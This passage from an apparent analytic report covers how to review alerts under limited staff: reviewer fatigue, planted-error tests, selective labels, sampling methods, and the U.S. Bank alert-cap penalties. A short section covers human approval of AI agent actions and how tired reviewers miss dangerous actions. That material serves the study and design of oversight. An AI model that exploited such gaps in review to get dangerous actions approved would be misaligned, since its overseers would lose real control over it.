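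DeCCaF needs only one analyst's past decision on each training alert, so it suits organisations where two people rarely review the same case. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and Leitão, 2023) provides a larger test set for such methods, with synthetic bank-fraud alerts, 50 simulated analysts and 300 combinations of teams and working conditions.

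DeCCaF treats an analyst's limit as a fixed number of alerts. It assumes that an analyst with a limit of 50 is as accurate on the 50th alert as on the first, so someone still has to find out what the limit should be.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let a person's accuracy vary with the number of cases they have already done. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% during a short warm-up and later falls towards 70%. Their system, FALCON, assigns each image to the person or the model based on the image and the person's workload so far. It aims for the highest total accuracy while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. It enforces those limits with Lagrange multipliers, the same device as the hypothetical fee on reviews in the four-group example.

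On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than existing methods at every division of work between person and model. It also did best when the simulated people stayed more than 80% accurate throughout.

But the people were all simulated, and the researchers chose how quickly they tired. On one dataset, their accuracy peaked at 80–100% and then fell towards 40–50%, while the model was right 65% of the time. A tired person was therefore less accurate than the model, so the results depended heavily on when FALCON used the person. The breast-screening experts showed no comparable decline. The simulation also leaves out recovery during breaks.

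### A simulation of too many agent approvals

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies these ideas to AI agents. The test set contains 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files, which Turan labelled by hand. Of these, 42 are safe, 52 need approval and 31 should be blocked. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a cutoff and sends the rest to a reviewer. Turan assigns these costs:

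| Type of action | Allowed automatically | Sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If reviewers never made mistakes, these costs would favour reviewing almost everything. Allowing one action that should be blocked adds 49 to the total cost, while not reviewing any of the 42 safe actions saves only 42. A cutoff would therefore not be worthwhile if it let through even one action that should be blocked.

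Turan then assumes that the reviewer tires. Let *C* be the number of careful reviews a person can do, and let *n* be the number of reviews so far. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), for *n* above *C*

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first *C* reviews. If *C* is 25, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. The simulation varies the guard's cutoff and counts how many of the 83 dangerous actions (those that need approval or should be blocked) are allowed by either the guard or the tired reviewer.

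| Careful reviews (*C*) | Best share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If a reviewer can do 25 careful reviews, about 35 dangerous actions get through at the best cutoff, compared with about 47 if the reviewer sees everything. The reviewer still sees 80 actions at the best cutoff, more than three times the number they can review carefully, because even a tired reviewer catches some dangerous actions.

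Nobody measured this fatigue curve, and no person took part as a reviewer. As Turan states, the results therefore show only what would follow if people tired in this way. The labels are also uncertain. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Two thirds of the actions in the test are dangerous, so it doesn't include the effect of dangerous actions being rare.

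The result also depends on the order of review. In this model, an extra review does harm only if it comes before a dangerous action and leaves the reviewer more tired. If the reviewer checked the actions in descending order of risk, the extra reviews would come last and could not affect the earlier ones. Reviewing everything would then let the fewest dangerous actions through, though it would take more time.

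A bank can often rank its alerts and review the riskiest first. An agent usually waits for an answer before continuing, so the reviewer can't compare its first action with later ones that don't exist yet. Raising the cutoff is then the main way to reserve the reviewer's attention for riskier actions. Excess alert volume can also be deliberate.

### Measuring careful capacity with planted errors

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many alerts they can handle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. Participants in Yan's study rated all three designs highly for control, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

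A team can measure how many reviews a person can do well by planting known harmful items and recording how many the reviewers catch. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*, which adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get because real threats are uncommon. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes a similar test for cybersecurity teams, using synthetic attacks.

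Planted items can also improve performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. In an experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68% to 76%. But when the researchers planted only one of two target letters, students got no better at finding the other. A team that plants only stolen-card payments may therefore see no improvement on other frauds, and its results would be weak evidence of how well reviewers catch them.

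Planting too many targets makes the test unrealistic. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 10% of the ordinary displays contained a target, but planted targets raised the overall share to 25%. A fraud team that planted fraudulent alerts in a similar proportion could overestimate how many frauds its reviewers catch when fraud is rare.

The next table gives invented results for a team whose reviewers each do 48 reviews a shift. The team plants about one harmful item in every 50 reviews, at random points in the shift, and continues until it has 250 results for each row.

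| Reviews since the start of the shift | Planted items caught |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | 84% |
| 13–24 | 82% |
| 25–36 | 66% |
| 37–48 | 45% |

If the team requires a catch rate of at least 80%, each reviewer can do 24 careful reviews a shift, half the number they complete. The later reviews may still be worth doing, because even at the lowest catch rate, reviewing an alert with an expected loss of $100 is worth about $45 and costs $20. But the most valuable alerts should come first, when reviewers are most likely to catch the harmful ones.

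With 250 planted items, an estimated catch rate near 80% is accurate to within about five percentage points. Five reviewers would together see about five planted items a day, so one estimate would take about ten weeks and all four rows would take most of a year. A smaller team could compare only the first and second halves of the shift. It should also compare busy and quiet days, since any increase in misses may come from hurrying rather than tiredness.

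The team should also record how often reviewers refuse legitimate items, because someone who refuses everything will catch every planted error. The planted items must look real, and approving one must have no effect. In Anthropic's test, the researchers changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

If reviewers miss most planted items even at the start of a shift, reducing the number of alerts will not be enough. The testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. A team with similar results should first check whether reviewers have the information, time and training to recognise the harm.

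## Measuring what the unreviewed alerts contain

Planted errors can show how many harmful items reviewers miss among the alerts they open, but they give no information about the alerts nobody opens. The organisation never finds out, for most of those unopened alerts, whether they were harmful.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A *label* is a known outcome, and labels are *selective* when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. In their example, a court only learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing if the judge grants bail.

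Selective labels make it hard to compare a new ranking with the one in use. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates this with small loans. The repayment record shows which decision was right when an officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, but there is no record to check when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved.

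Suppose a new model's top 100 alerts include 70 that the team has already reviewed and found 10 harmful among. Nobody has checked the other 30, so precision in the top 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. To narrow that range without further assumptions, the team has to review some of the 30.

### How the feedback loop works

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, described in 2017 how selective labels affect a bank's fraud model:

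1. The model ranks the day's payments by estimated probability of fraud.
2. Investigators check the cards with the riskiest payments and label all the recent payments on those cards.
3. Over the following weeks, some cardholders dispute payments that nobody checked, and these also receive labels.
4. After a set time, the bank counts every undisputed payment as genuine.
5. The bank retrains the model on these labels, and the new model ranks the next day's payments.

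A fraud that both the ranking and the cardholder miss enters the training data as a genuine payment. The retrained model may then give similar payments lower scores, making investigators less likely to open one. Cardholders' complaints limit this effect in card fraud, but money laundering often has no victim watching the account, so a pattern that the ranking misses could stay hidden for years.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several models on more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. A model trained only on investigators' verdicts chose those cards better than one trained only on the older, delayed labels, but it had by far the worst AUROC across all payments. A manager who looked only at precision among the top 100 cards would not have noticed this.

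They also tried a standard correction, which gives less weight to the kinds of payment that investigators are most likely to check. This made the top of the ranking less precise, because the payments most likely to be checked were also the most likely to be fraudulent. The correction worked when they instead drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the model has all the information the human decision-makers had. Reweighting can make a few reviewed payments stand for many similar ones, but it can't help with a type of payment that nobody has reviewed.

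Insurers have the same problem if they investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated this policy and found that the model might never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated. They also tried choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability, so that a claim rated at 10% was twice as likely to be investigated as one rated at 5%. With that policy, the model appeared to learn the true pattern.

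### A ranking that is wrong only among the unreviewed

Selective labels, which exist only for reviewed cases, can reverse a ranking. Suppose a fraud model uses only payment data, while investigators also hear from branch staff about worried customers. Of 10,000 ordinary-looking payments, 100 are fraudulent. Investigators open these payments only after a report from a branch, which happens for 60 of the frauds and 40 of the legitimate payments. Another 1,000 payments look odd, and 5% of them are fraudulent. Investigators check 200 of these at random. A model trained on the reviewed payments would rank ordinary-looking payments as riskier, because 60% of those reviewed are fraudulent, compared with about 5% of the reviewed odd-looking ones. Across all payments, the fraud rates are 1% for ordinary-looking payments and 5% for odd-looking ones.

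| Type of payment | Fraudulent among reviewed | Fraudulent among unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 60% | 0.4% |
| Odd-looking | 5% | 5% |

A model trained on the verdicts would rank ordinary-looking payments far above odd-looking ones. A test on other reviewed payments would confirm that ranking, but among unreviewed payments, odd-looking ones are about 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as ordinary-looking ones.

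Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a reversal of this kind in heart medicine. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) which patients would need a stent or bypass. The models' AUROCs were 0.740 to 0.770 among patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and patients with a normal ECG tend to get the invasive test only if doctors see other signs of danger. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore look like a sign of disease.

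The two sets of figures measure different outcomes. Untested patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so Schubert and colleagues counted serious cardiac events within 30 days instead. The change in outcome probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because models trained on conditions that show clearly on an ECG still had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709.

### Just below the cutoff, or everywhere

*Below-cutoff sampling* means reviewing some of the alerts that the rule would have skipped. A team can choose alerts from just below the cutoff or sample at random from all the skipped alerts, depending on what it wants to learn.

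In the four-group example, a team that uses its 100 reviews on all of group A and 80 alerts from group C skips 900 alerts. The next in rank are the other 20 in C, then the 60 in B. The team can sample these alerts to test whether to move the cutoff. If about one in five of the sampled B alerts is harmful, a B alert is worth about $100 on average, as predicted, and the team has a good case for 60 more reviews at $20 each. U.S. Bank ran below-threshold tests of this kind.

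But a sample from just below the cutoff would include nothing from group D. Suppose 5% of D is harmful, not the 1% that the scores imply. The group's expected loss would then be $41,000 a day instead of $8,200, and the team wouldn't find out. In a random sample of all 900 skipped alerts, about nine in ten would come from D, so the team could detect the error. The team could also use this sample to estimate the total *unreviewed risk*, the expected loss from all the alerts that nobody reviews.

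### How many reviews a random sample needs

If a share *p* of the skipped alerts is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones all turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p*:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If the true share were above the bound, a sample of that size would contain at least one harmful alert more than 95% of the time.

| Random alerts reviewed, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the harmful share | Harmful alerts this allows among 900 |
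|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 233 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 44 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 4 or 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Finding no harmful alerts in a sample of 60 is weak evidence that the skipped alerts are harmless. In the original example, about 21 of the 900 skipped alerts are harmful, yet roughly a quarter of random samples of 60 would contain none of them.

The bound also limits the number of harmful alerts, but not the money lost. Four or five harmful alerts a day would cost under $5,000 if each led to a $1,000 loss, but about $45,000 if each led to a $10,000 loss.

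The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI agents. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of agents on business tasks such as correcting contract prices. For a task with no damage in eight runs, the 95% interval for the damage rate has an upper limit of 36.9%. (The interval is two-sided, so its upper limit is higher than the table's bound would be.) One task had damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, about a third of eight-run tests would show no damage.

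Finding at least one example of a common problem takes far fewer reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people understand the work in AI-run research projects. If 25% of audits would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the same chance requires 459 audits. The proposal lets auditors choose most of their targets but recommends selecting some at random or by stratified sampling to track trends.

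Random sampling becomes impractical for very rare harms. In the earlier card-payment example, the system marked 90% of frauds, leaving about one fraud in every 64,000 unmarked payments. A bank would have to review about 190,000 of these at random to expect three frauds. For unmarked payments, it has to rely more on customers' complaints or sample more heavily from the kinds of payments that are more likely to be fraudulent.

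### What the sample costs

If the team in the example gives 10 of its 100 reviews to random sampling, it could prevent up to $5,000 less in losses a day, because each of those reviews would have prevented $500 on average. The random reviews prevent only about $32 each. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that random review is a poor way to catch fraud because the share detected rises only in proportion to the share inspected.

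At 10 random reviews a day, the team needs 60 working days to complete 600, at a net cost of about $280,000. If it could pay for 10 extra reviews a day instead, the same 600 would cost $12,000 in staff time. An organisation that can add capacity should therefore pay for the random reviews separately.

The result can be worth even the higher cost of $280,000. If 5% of group D is harmful, reviewing the whole group would cost $16,400 a day and prevent $41,000 in harm. Once the organisation had hired enough reviewers, the net saving of $24,600 a day would cover the $280,000 in about 12 days. The team could also suspect the problem well before day 60, because its first 100 random reviews would turn up four or five harmful alerts from D instead of the one expected from the scores.

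Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered such sampling unrealistic for a card-fraud team. They argued that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, and that every such check would leave a riskier payment unchecked. Managers who want a random sample may have to set aside time for it and exclude those checks from any measure of how many frauds each investigator finds.

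### Sampling some groups more heavily

Most alerts in a simple random sample come from the largest group. In *stratified sampling*, the team divides the skipped alerts into groups, or strata, and chooses how many to draw at random from each, so it can review more of the alerts with large possible losses.

The team must correct for the unequal chances of selection. If an alert had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, its loss counts 20 times, because it stands for 20 similar alerts. This is the *Horvitz–Thompson* estimate:

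estimated total loss = sum of (loss found in each sampled alert / its probability of selection)

Suppose the team pays for 10 extra reviews a day for 20 days and divides the 200 reviews among the alerts that its ranking skipped:

| Skipped alerts | Number | Reviewed | Chance of selection | Harmful | Loss found | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of group C | 400 | 40 | 1 in 10 | 2 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
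| Group B | 1,200 | 60 | 1 in 20 | 12 | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| Group D | 16,400 | 100 | 1 in 164 | 1 | $1,000 | $164,000 |
| Total | 18,000 | 200 | | 15 | $27,000 | $484,000 |

The weighted total is $24,200 a day, which matches the true figure in the example. Without weights, the average loss of $135 per reviewed alert would give a total of $2.43 million, which is five times too high.

The invented sample happened to contain the expected number of harmful alerts in each group. Real samples vary, and the single harmful alert in D accounts for a third of the total. If 1% of D is harmful, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful alerts more than a third of the time, and the estimate would fall to $320,000. Weighting makes the estimate correct on average, but any one estimate is unreliable when some alerts have a very small chance of selection. The method also doesn't work for alerts that have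 no chance of selection.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) applies probability sampling to social media, using machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it. Cheaper labels allow larger samples, but any labeling mistakes the language model makes carry over to the prevalence estimate.

### Tax audits that also measure the tax gap

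The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audits to collect unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. For the estimate, its research programme audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

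Adaptive Bin Sampling groups tax returns by predicted underpayment, gives the higher groups a greater chance of audit, picks at random within each group, and weights the results by the probability of selection. The study that introduced it compared it with other methods on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating each year's sample as the whole population so that the true total was known. Each method selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results after a year's delay.

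| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error (bias) | Spread of estimates | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
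| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first two methods estimated the total from a model's predictions for all the returns. Adaptive Bin Sampling removed nearly all the bias and found about 5% less tax than choosing the highest predictions, a difference within the study's margin of error. But its estimates varied widely. With bias and spread combined, a typical estimate was off by about 31%, compared with 19% when only the returns with the highest predictions were audited and 10% when a tenth of the audits were chosen at random.

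Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider model-based estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out over several years, as random errors tend to. An agency that audits only the cases with the highest predictions also can't tell how large its bias is. A fraud team that needs a usable figure each month might still prefer to choose most of its queue by rank and a tenth at random, and use the random alerts to check the model's estimate.

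By 2024 the IRS was piloting AI to choose its research audits, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. GAO (2026) also describes major staff reductions at the IRS in 2025, which would make it harder to spare staff for research audits.

Even a random sample measures only the harm that reviewers can recognise. The IRS adjusts its estimate for underpayments that its examiners missed, and GAO reports that this raises the figure for individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. An alert team could make a similar adjustment by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, 600 random reviews that find no harm support an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harm, rather than 0.5%.

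### Random inspections at customs

*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) tested whether random inspections improve later rankings. Customs officers in three African countries had inspected nearly every import for several years, so the researchers knew which goods a smaller programme would have missed. They simulated gradually reducing inspections to 10% of imports and retrained the model each week on what the inspections found.

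One policy always inspected the highest-ranked goods. The other used 90% of its inspections on the highest-ranked goods and chose the rest at random. The table shows the extra duty each policy collected, as a share of the most that could have been collected by inspecting any 10% of the goods.

| Country | Ranked only | 90% ranked, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
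| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, trade patterns changed, but the ranked-only model kept selecting importers that had already been inspected. Over the simulation, it selected goods from 1,392 importers. A mixed policy selected goods from 8,744 importers through exploration, and its ranking then selected goods from 7,944. One importer had made 59 declarations over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, before an exploratory inspection found a fraud. Ranked inspections then caught larger frauds by the same importer.

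The best share of exploratory inspections ranged from 1% in country M to 30% in country T. On a synthetic dataset covering a single year, ranking alone did slightly better, with 30.3% against 29.1%. Choosing unfamiliar or uncertain goods instead of random ones added at most about one percentage point in country T. A team could therefore start with a small random share, which also lets it estimate what it is missing, and increase the share if the sample contains frauds that the ranking placed low.

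Exploration produced no such gain in the tax data. Henderson and colleagues suggest that their model's errors and yearly changes in tax returns already made the highest-ranked audits varied enough to learn from. Every method they tested also started with two years of random audits. A bank that has reviewed only its top-ranked alerts for years has no random sample to start from.

### No alert is certain to escape

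Kim and colleagues also recommend randomness as a defence against importers who work out how the model chooses. Someone who learns that a bank never reviews payments below a certain rank can keep every payment below it. If the team randomly reviews 10 of the 910 skipped alerts each day, each has about a 1.1% chance of review. If a criminal sends 50 such payments, there is about a 42% chance that a reviewer opens at least one.

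The protection is much weaker against a single large fraud, which would still have nearly a 99% chance of escaping. A team worried about such frauds can give large payments a higher chance of selection, as long as it records those chances and uses them to weight the results.

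## Banks that limited alerts to fit their staff, and what regulators allow

U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, sampled alerts from just below its cutoffs for about five years. The samples showed that it was missing a large amount of suspicious activity. The bank stopped sampling in April 2012, and in 2018 US authorities penalised it for this and other failures.

Most of the details come from *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act.

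### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

The bank's monitoring software ran 22 queries, or rules for spotting suspicious patterns, on customers' transactions. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a certain number of alerts each month. It also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts.

The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. It had 25 to 30 for much of the period, and only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In December 2009, the anti-money-laundering (AML) officer warned the chief compliance officer that the staff was already "stretched dangerously thin". The AML officer expected alerts to rise by 47% and law enforcement inquiries by 123%, and in April 2010 asked to discuss hiring. The chief compliance officer chose instead to fit the monitoring to the existing staff.

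Another practice also kept suspicious activity from investigators. Once an account had triggered an alert, the queries could not raise another on it for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report. A 2013 review of just three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that the reviewers classed as productive.

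The bank also left many alerts unopened. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, but the bank had examined fewer than 100.

### What the tests and later reviews found

In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that, on average, 50% of the transactions reviewed in its below-cutoff tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. At that rate, an extra investigator reviewing 40 alerts a month would find about 20 cases to report.

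Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that the bank would review more alerts, but the bank ended the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended them because they showed it was failing to address an ongoing problem.

Around 2014, a consultant hired by the bank sampled 68 accounts that the queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits. For 26 of them, or 38%, the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. If the sample was random, the share among all such accounts was probably between 28% and 50%.

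The bank then searched old transactions for activity it should have reported. These *look-backs* led to 2,121 late reports:

| What the look-back covered | Period | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Parts of July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Transfers through an outside money transmitter | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
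| High-risk customers and cash services | Parts of May 2014 to April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the first two rows, 1,528 reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity, to alert suppression. The 987 reports from the first look-back more directly measure what the bank missed because of the caps, since the second look-back covered months after the bank had stopped setting a monthly number of alerts. Both figures understate the total because each look-back examined six-month periods, while the caps lasted at least five years.

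The look-backs generated more than 24,000 new alerts, so there were about nine late reports for every 100 alerts. That is much less than the 50% found just below the limits. The difference could mean that the software had ranked the alerts roughly correctly, with the most suspicious of the skipped alerts near the cutoff. But the look-backs also covered failures other than the caps, and one report can cover several alerts.

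### Hiding the caps, and the penalties

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal supervisor, had warned the bank several times not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff. The bank took steps to keep the OCC from learning about the caps. Compliance employees generally told regulators about weaknesses only when specifically asked.

In 2012, the bank hired new officials to run its anti-money-laundering programme. Their predecessors discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, saying that regulators already knew about the bank's monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps as a manipulation of the system's output. The chief compliance officer removed the references to caps from a draft. That year, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer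 wrote that the programme used "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the OCC.

The penalties totaled $613 million. U.S. Bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million to settle criminal charges, including a $75 million penalty from the OCC. FinCEN assessed $185 million but required only $70 million beyond the criminal settlement, and the Federal Reserve added $15 million.

Besides the caps, these penalties covered the bank's failure to monitor some money transfers, its poor ratings of customers' risk and about 5,000 inaccurate reports on cash transactions. Even so, the bank saved less on investigators than it paid in penalties. If an investigator cost $150,000 a year, doubling the team of 30 for five years would have cost $22.5 million.

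In 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had warned him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate.

FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for similar conduct. In 2010, Wachovia agreed to pay $160 million in a case that mainly concerned money moved for Mexican currency exchange houses. The bank's failings included limiting alerts to the number its compliance staff could handle.

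These earlier cases mattered in 2018 because FinCEN had told the industry that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless. In a civil case, the government can show a willful violation by proving reckless disregard or willful blindness, without proving that the bank knew it was breaking the law or meant any harm.

### Which faults a good ranking would have fixed

U.S. Bank's limits resembled a capacity cutoff because staffing determined how many alerts the investigators saw. The alerts also had some kind of order, since testers could choose those immediately below the limit. A hypothetical alternative would be to rank all the bank's alerts by calibrated score and review as many as 30 investigators could handle.

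| What the bank did | Would a good ranking have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Capped the largest queries separately | Yes |
| Blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days | Yes, if the ranking included repeat alerts |
| Set the number of alerts by staffing | Only in part |
| Left some money transfers out of its monitoring | No |
| Ignored the results of its tests | No |
| Stopped the tests | No |
| Hid the caps from its regulator | No |

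Separate caps for each query waste reviews because the last alert reviewed under one query may be much less suspicious than the first alert skipped under another. Suppose a team reviews 100 alerts, 60 from a capped query and 40 from an uncapped one. The next 20 alerts from the capped query, which go unreviewed, each have a 50% chance of leading to a report, while the last 20 reviewed from the uncapped query each have a 5% chance. Moving 20 reviews from the uncapped query to the capped one would produce about nine more reports with the same staff.

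The 90-day rule also ranked alerts poorly. It automatically excluded alerts that came soon after a suspicious activity report on the same account, when such an account may deserve a higher place in the queue. A bank might reasonably add the new alert to an open investigation, provided the investigator sees the new activity.

Ranking the alerts better would not have made the team large enough. If half the alerts just below the limit were reportable, even a perfectly ranked queue would have left out many cases worth reporting. The alerts left out would have been the least suspicious, but they could still have been very suspicious.

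Software also can't rank transactions that it never scores. From May 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank let non-customers use its branches to send money through a large outside money transmitter. The bank considered these transfers among its riskiest products but didn't run them through its monitoring system. Employees referred some of them for review, but the anti-money-laundering department investigated none of these referrals until June 2013.

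The bank would also have needed someone independent to check the ranking. The OCC had criticised the bank's validation of the monitoring software since 2008. In response, the manager responsible for the software wrote the validation and asked a colleague to read and sign it. The manager told the colleague a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

The U.S. Bank case shows that a bank can't defend a capacity cutoff by citing its staffing budget after its own tests have shown that the budget is too small. The case doesn't establish that every capacity cutoff is unlawful, because the last three faults in the table, which are the most serious, don't depend on the rule used to select alerts. A bank with a fixed cutoff could also ignore evidence that the cutoff was too high, stop collecting that evidence and mislead its supervisor.

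### New York's proposed ban

In 2015, the New York Department of Financial Services proposed a rule, Part 504, that included a direct ban on changing a monitoring programme to fit the staff. A marked-up copy of *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* compares the proposal with the final version of June 2016.

The proposal would have barred an institution from changing its programme if its reason was a lack of resources to review the alerts or a wish to avoid or reduce suspicious activity reports.

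Such a ban would have prevented U.S. Bank's caps, but it could also have prevented sensible changes. Suppose one query produces 5,000 alerts a month, and a random sample of 600 contains nothing reportable. A bank short of investigators would have good reason to retire the query and move its investigators to alerts more likely to lead to a report. Under the proposed wording, that change might have been illegal because a staff shortage prompted it.

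The final rule has no such ban. Instead, an institution that identifies a part of its programme needing material improvement must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and must let the regulator inspect those documents. Justia, a legal website, publishes a version of the rule current to March 2024 with the same wording.

Several other requirements in the final rule still limit what a bank can do when it is short of staff. Where they apply, the bank must:

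- fund a programme that complies with the rule
- have qualified people to manage cases and make decisions about alerts
- use thresholds designed to detect potential money laundering or other illegal activity
- document the assumptions behind its thresholds and keep analysing whether they are still relevant

The board or a senior officer must also confirm each year that the programme complies.

Under the final rule, a staff shortage is no longer in itself an improper reason for a change, but a bank would still be in breach if its thresholds hid obvious laundering or its programme lacked the money to review it. A bank that cited the deletion as a decision to allow staff-driven changes would therefore be reading too much into it. U.S. Bank's test results would probably have required it to document the problem and a plan to fix it. Stopping the tests would have been hard to reconcile with the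 duty to keep analysing thresholds.

### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

FinCEN (2026) has proposed rules for anti-money-laundering programmes at banks and ten other kinds of financial institution. The rules would require institutions to direct more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and activities rather than lower-risk ones. This wording comes from the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, so the principle is already in federal law.

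FinCEN's 2024 proposal said only that programmes should take higher and lower risks into account. Commenters objected that examiners might still penalise a bank for moving resources away from lower risks. FinCEN has withdrawn that proposal and now describes risk-based allocation as an important departure from current practice. It wants banks to be able to move resources without fear of criticism from examiners.

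The new proposal also separates a bank's duty to *establish* a programme from its duty to *maintain* it. Establishing a programme means designing one suited to the bank's risks, with internal controls, independent testing, training and a responsible officer. Maintaining it means carrying it out "in all material respects". If the design is sound, FinCEN and bank supervisors could take major action under the programme rule only for significant or systemic failures to carry it out. The proposal would not limit action against a bank whose design is inadequate.

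FinCEN published the proposal on 10 April 2026 and accepted comments until 9 June. The OCC (2026) and two other federal regulators proposed parallel rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July. The law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), still described FinCEN's rule as a proposal on 26 October. The proposed rule would allow 12 months for implementation, according to another law firm, Troutman (2026). Even if FinCEN had issued a final rule at the end of October, banks would have had until late 2027 to comply.

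Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Davis Polk's *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement* (2026) describes the proposals as ostensibly raising the threshold for enforcement. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the basic structure of banks' obligations would stay the same and calls it unclear whether banks would allocate resources very differently.

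### Does risk-based allocation permit a capacity cutoff?

A bank could make a good case that a capacity cutoff is what FinCEN asks for. If investigators work down a ranked list, they always spend their time on the riskiest alert left, and the alerts they never reach are the lower-risk ones. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. It also believes banks know their own risks best, and it doesn't want examiners to second-guess reasonable decisions about resources.

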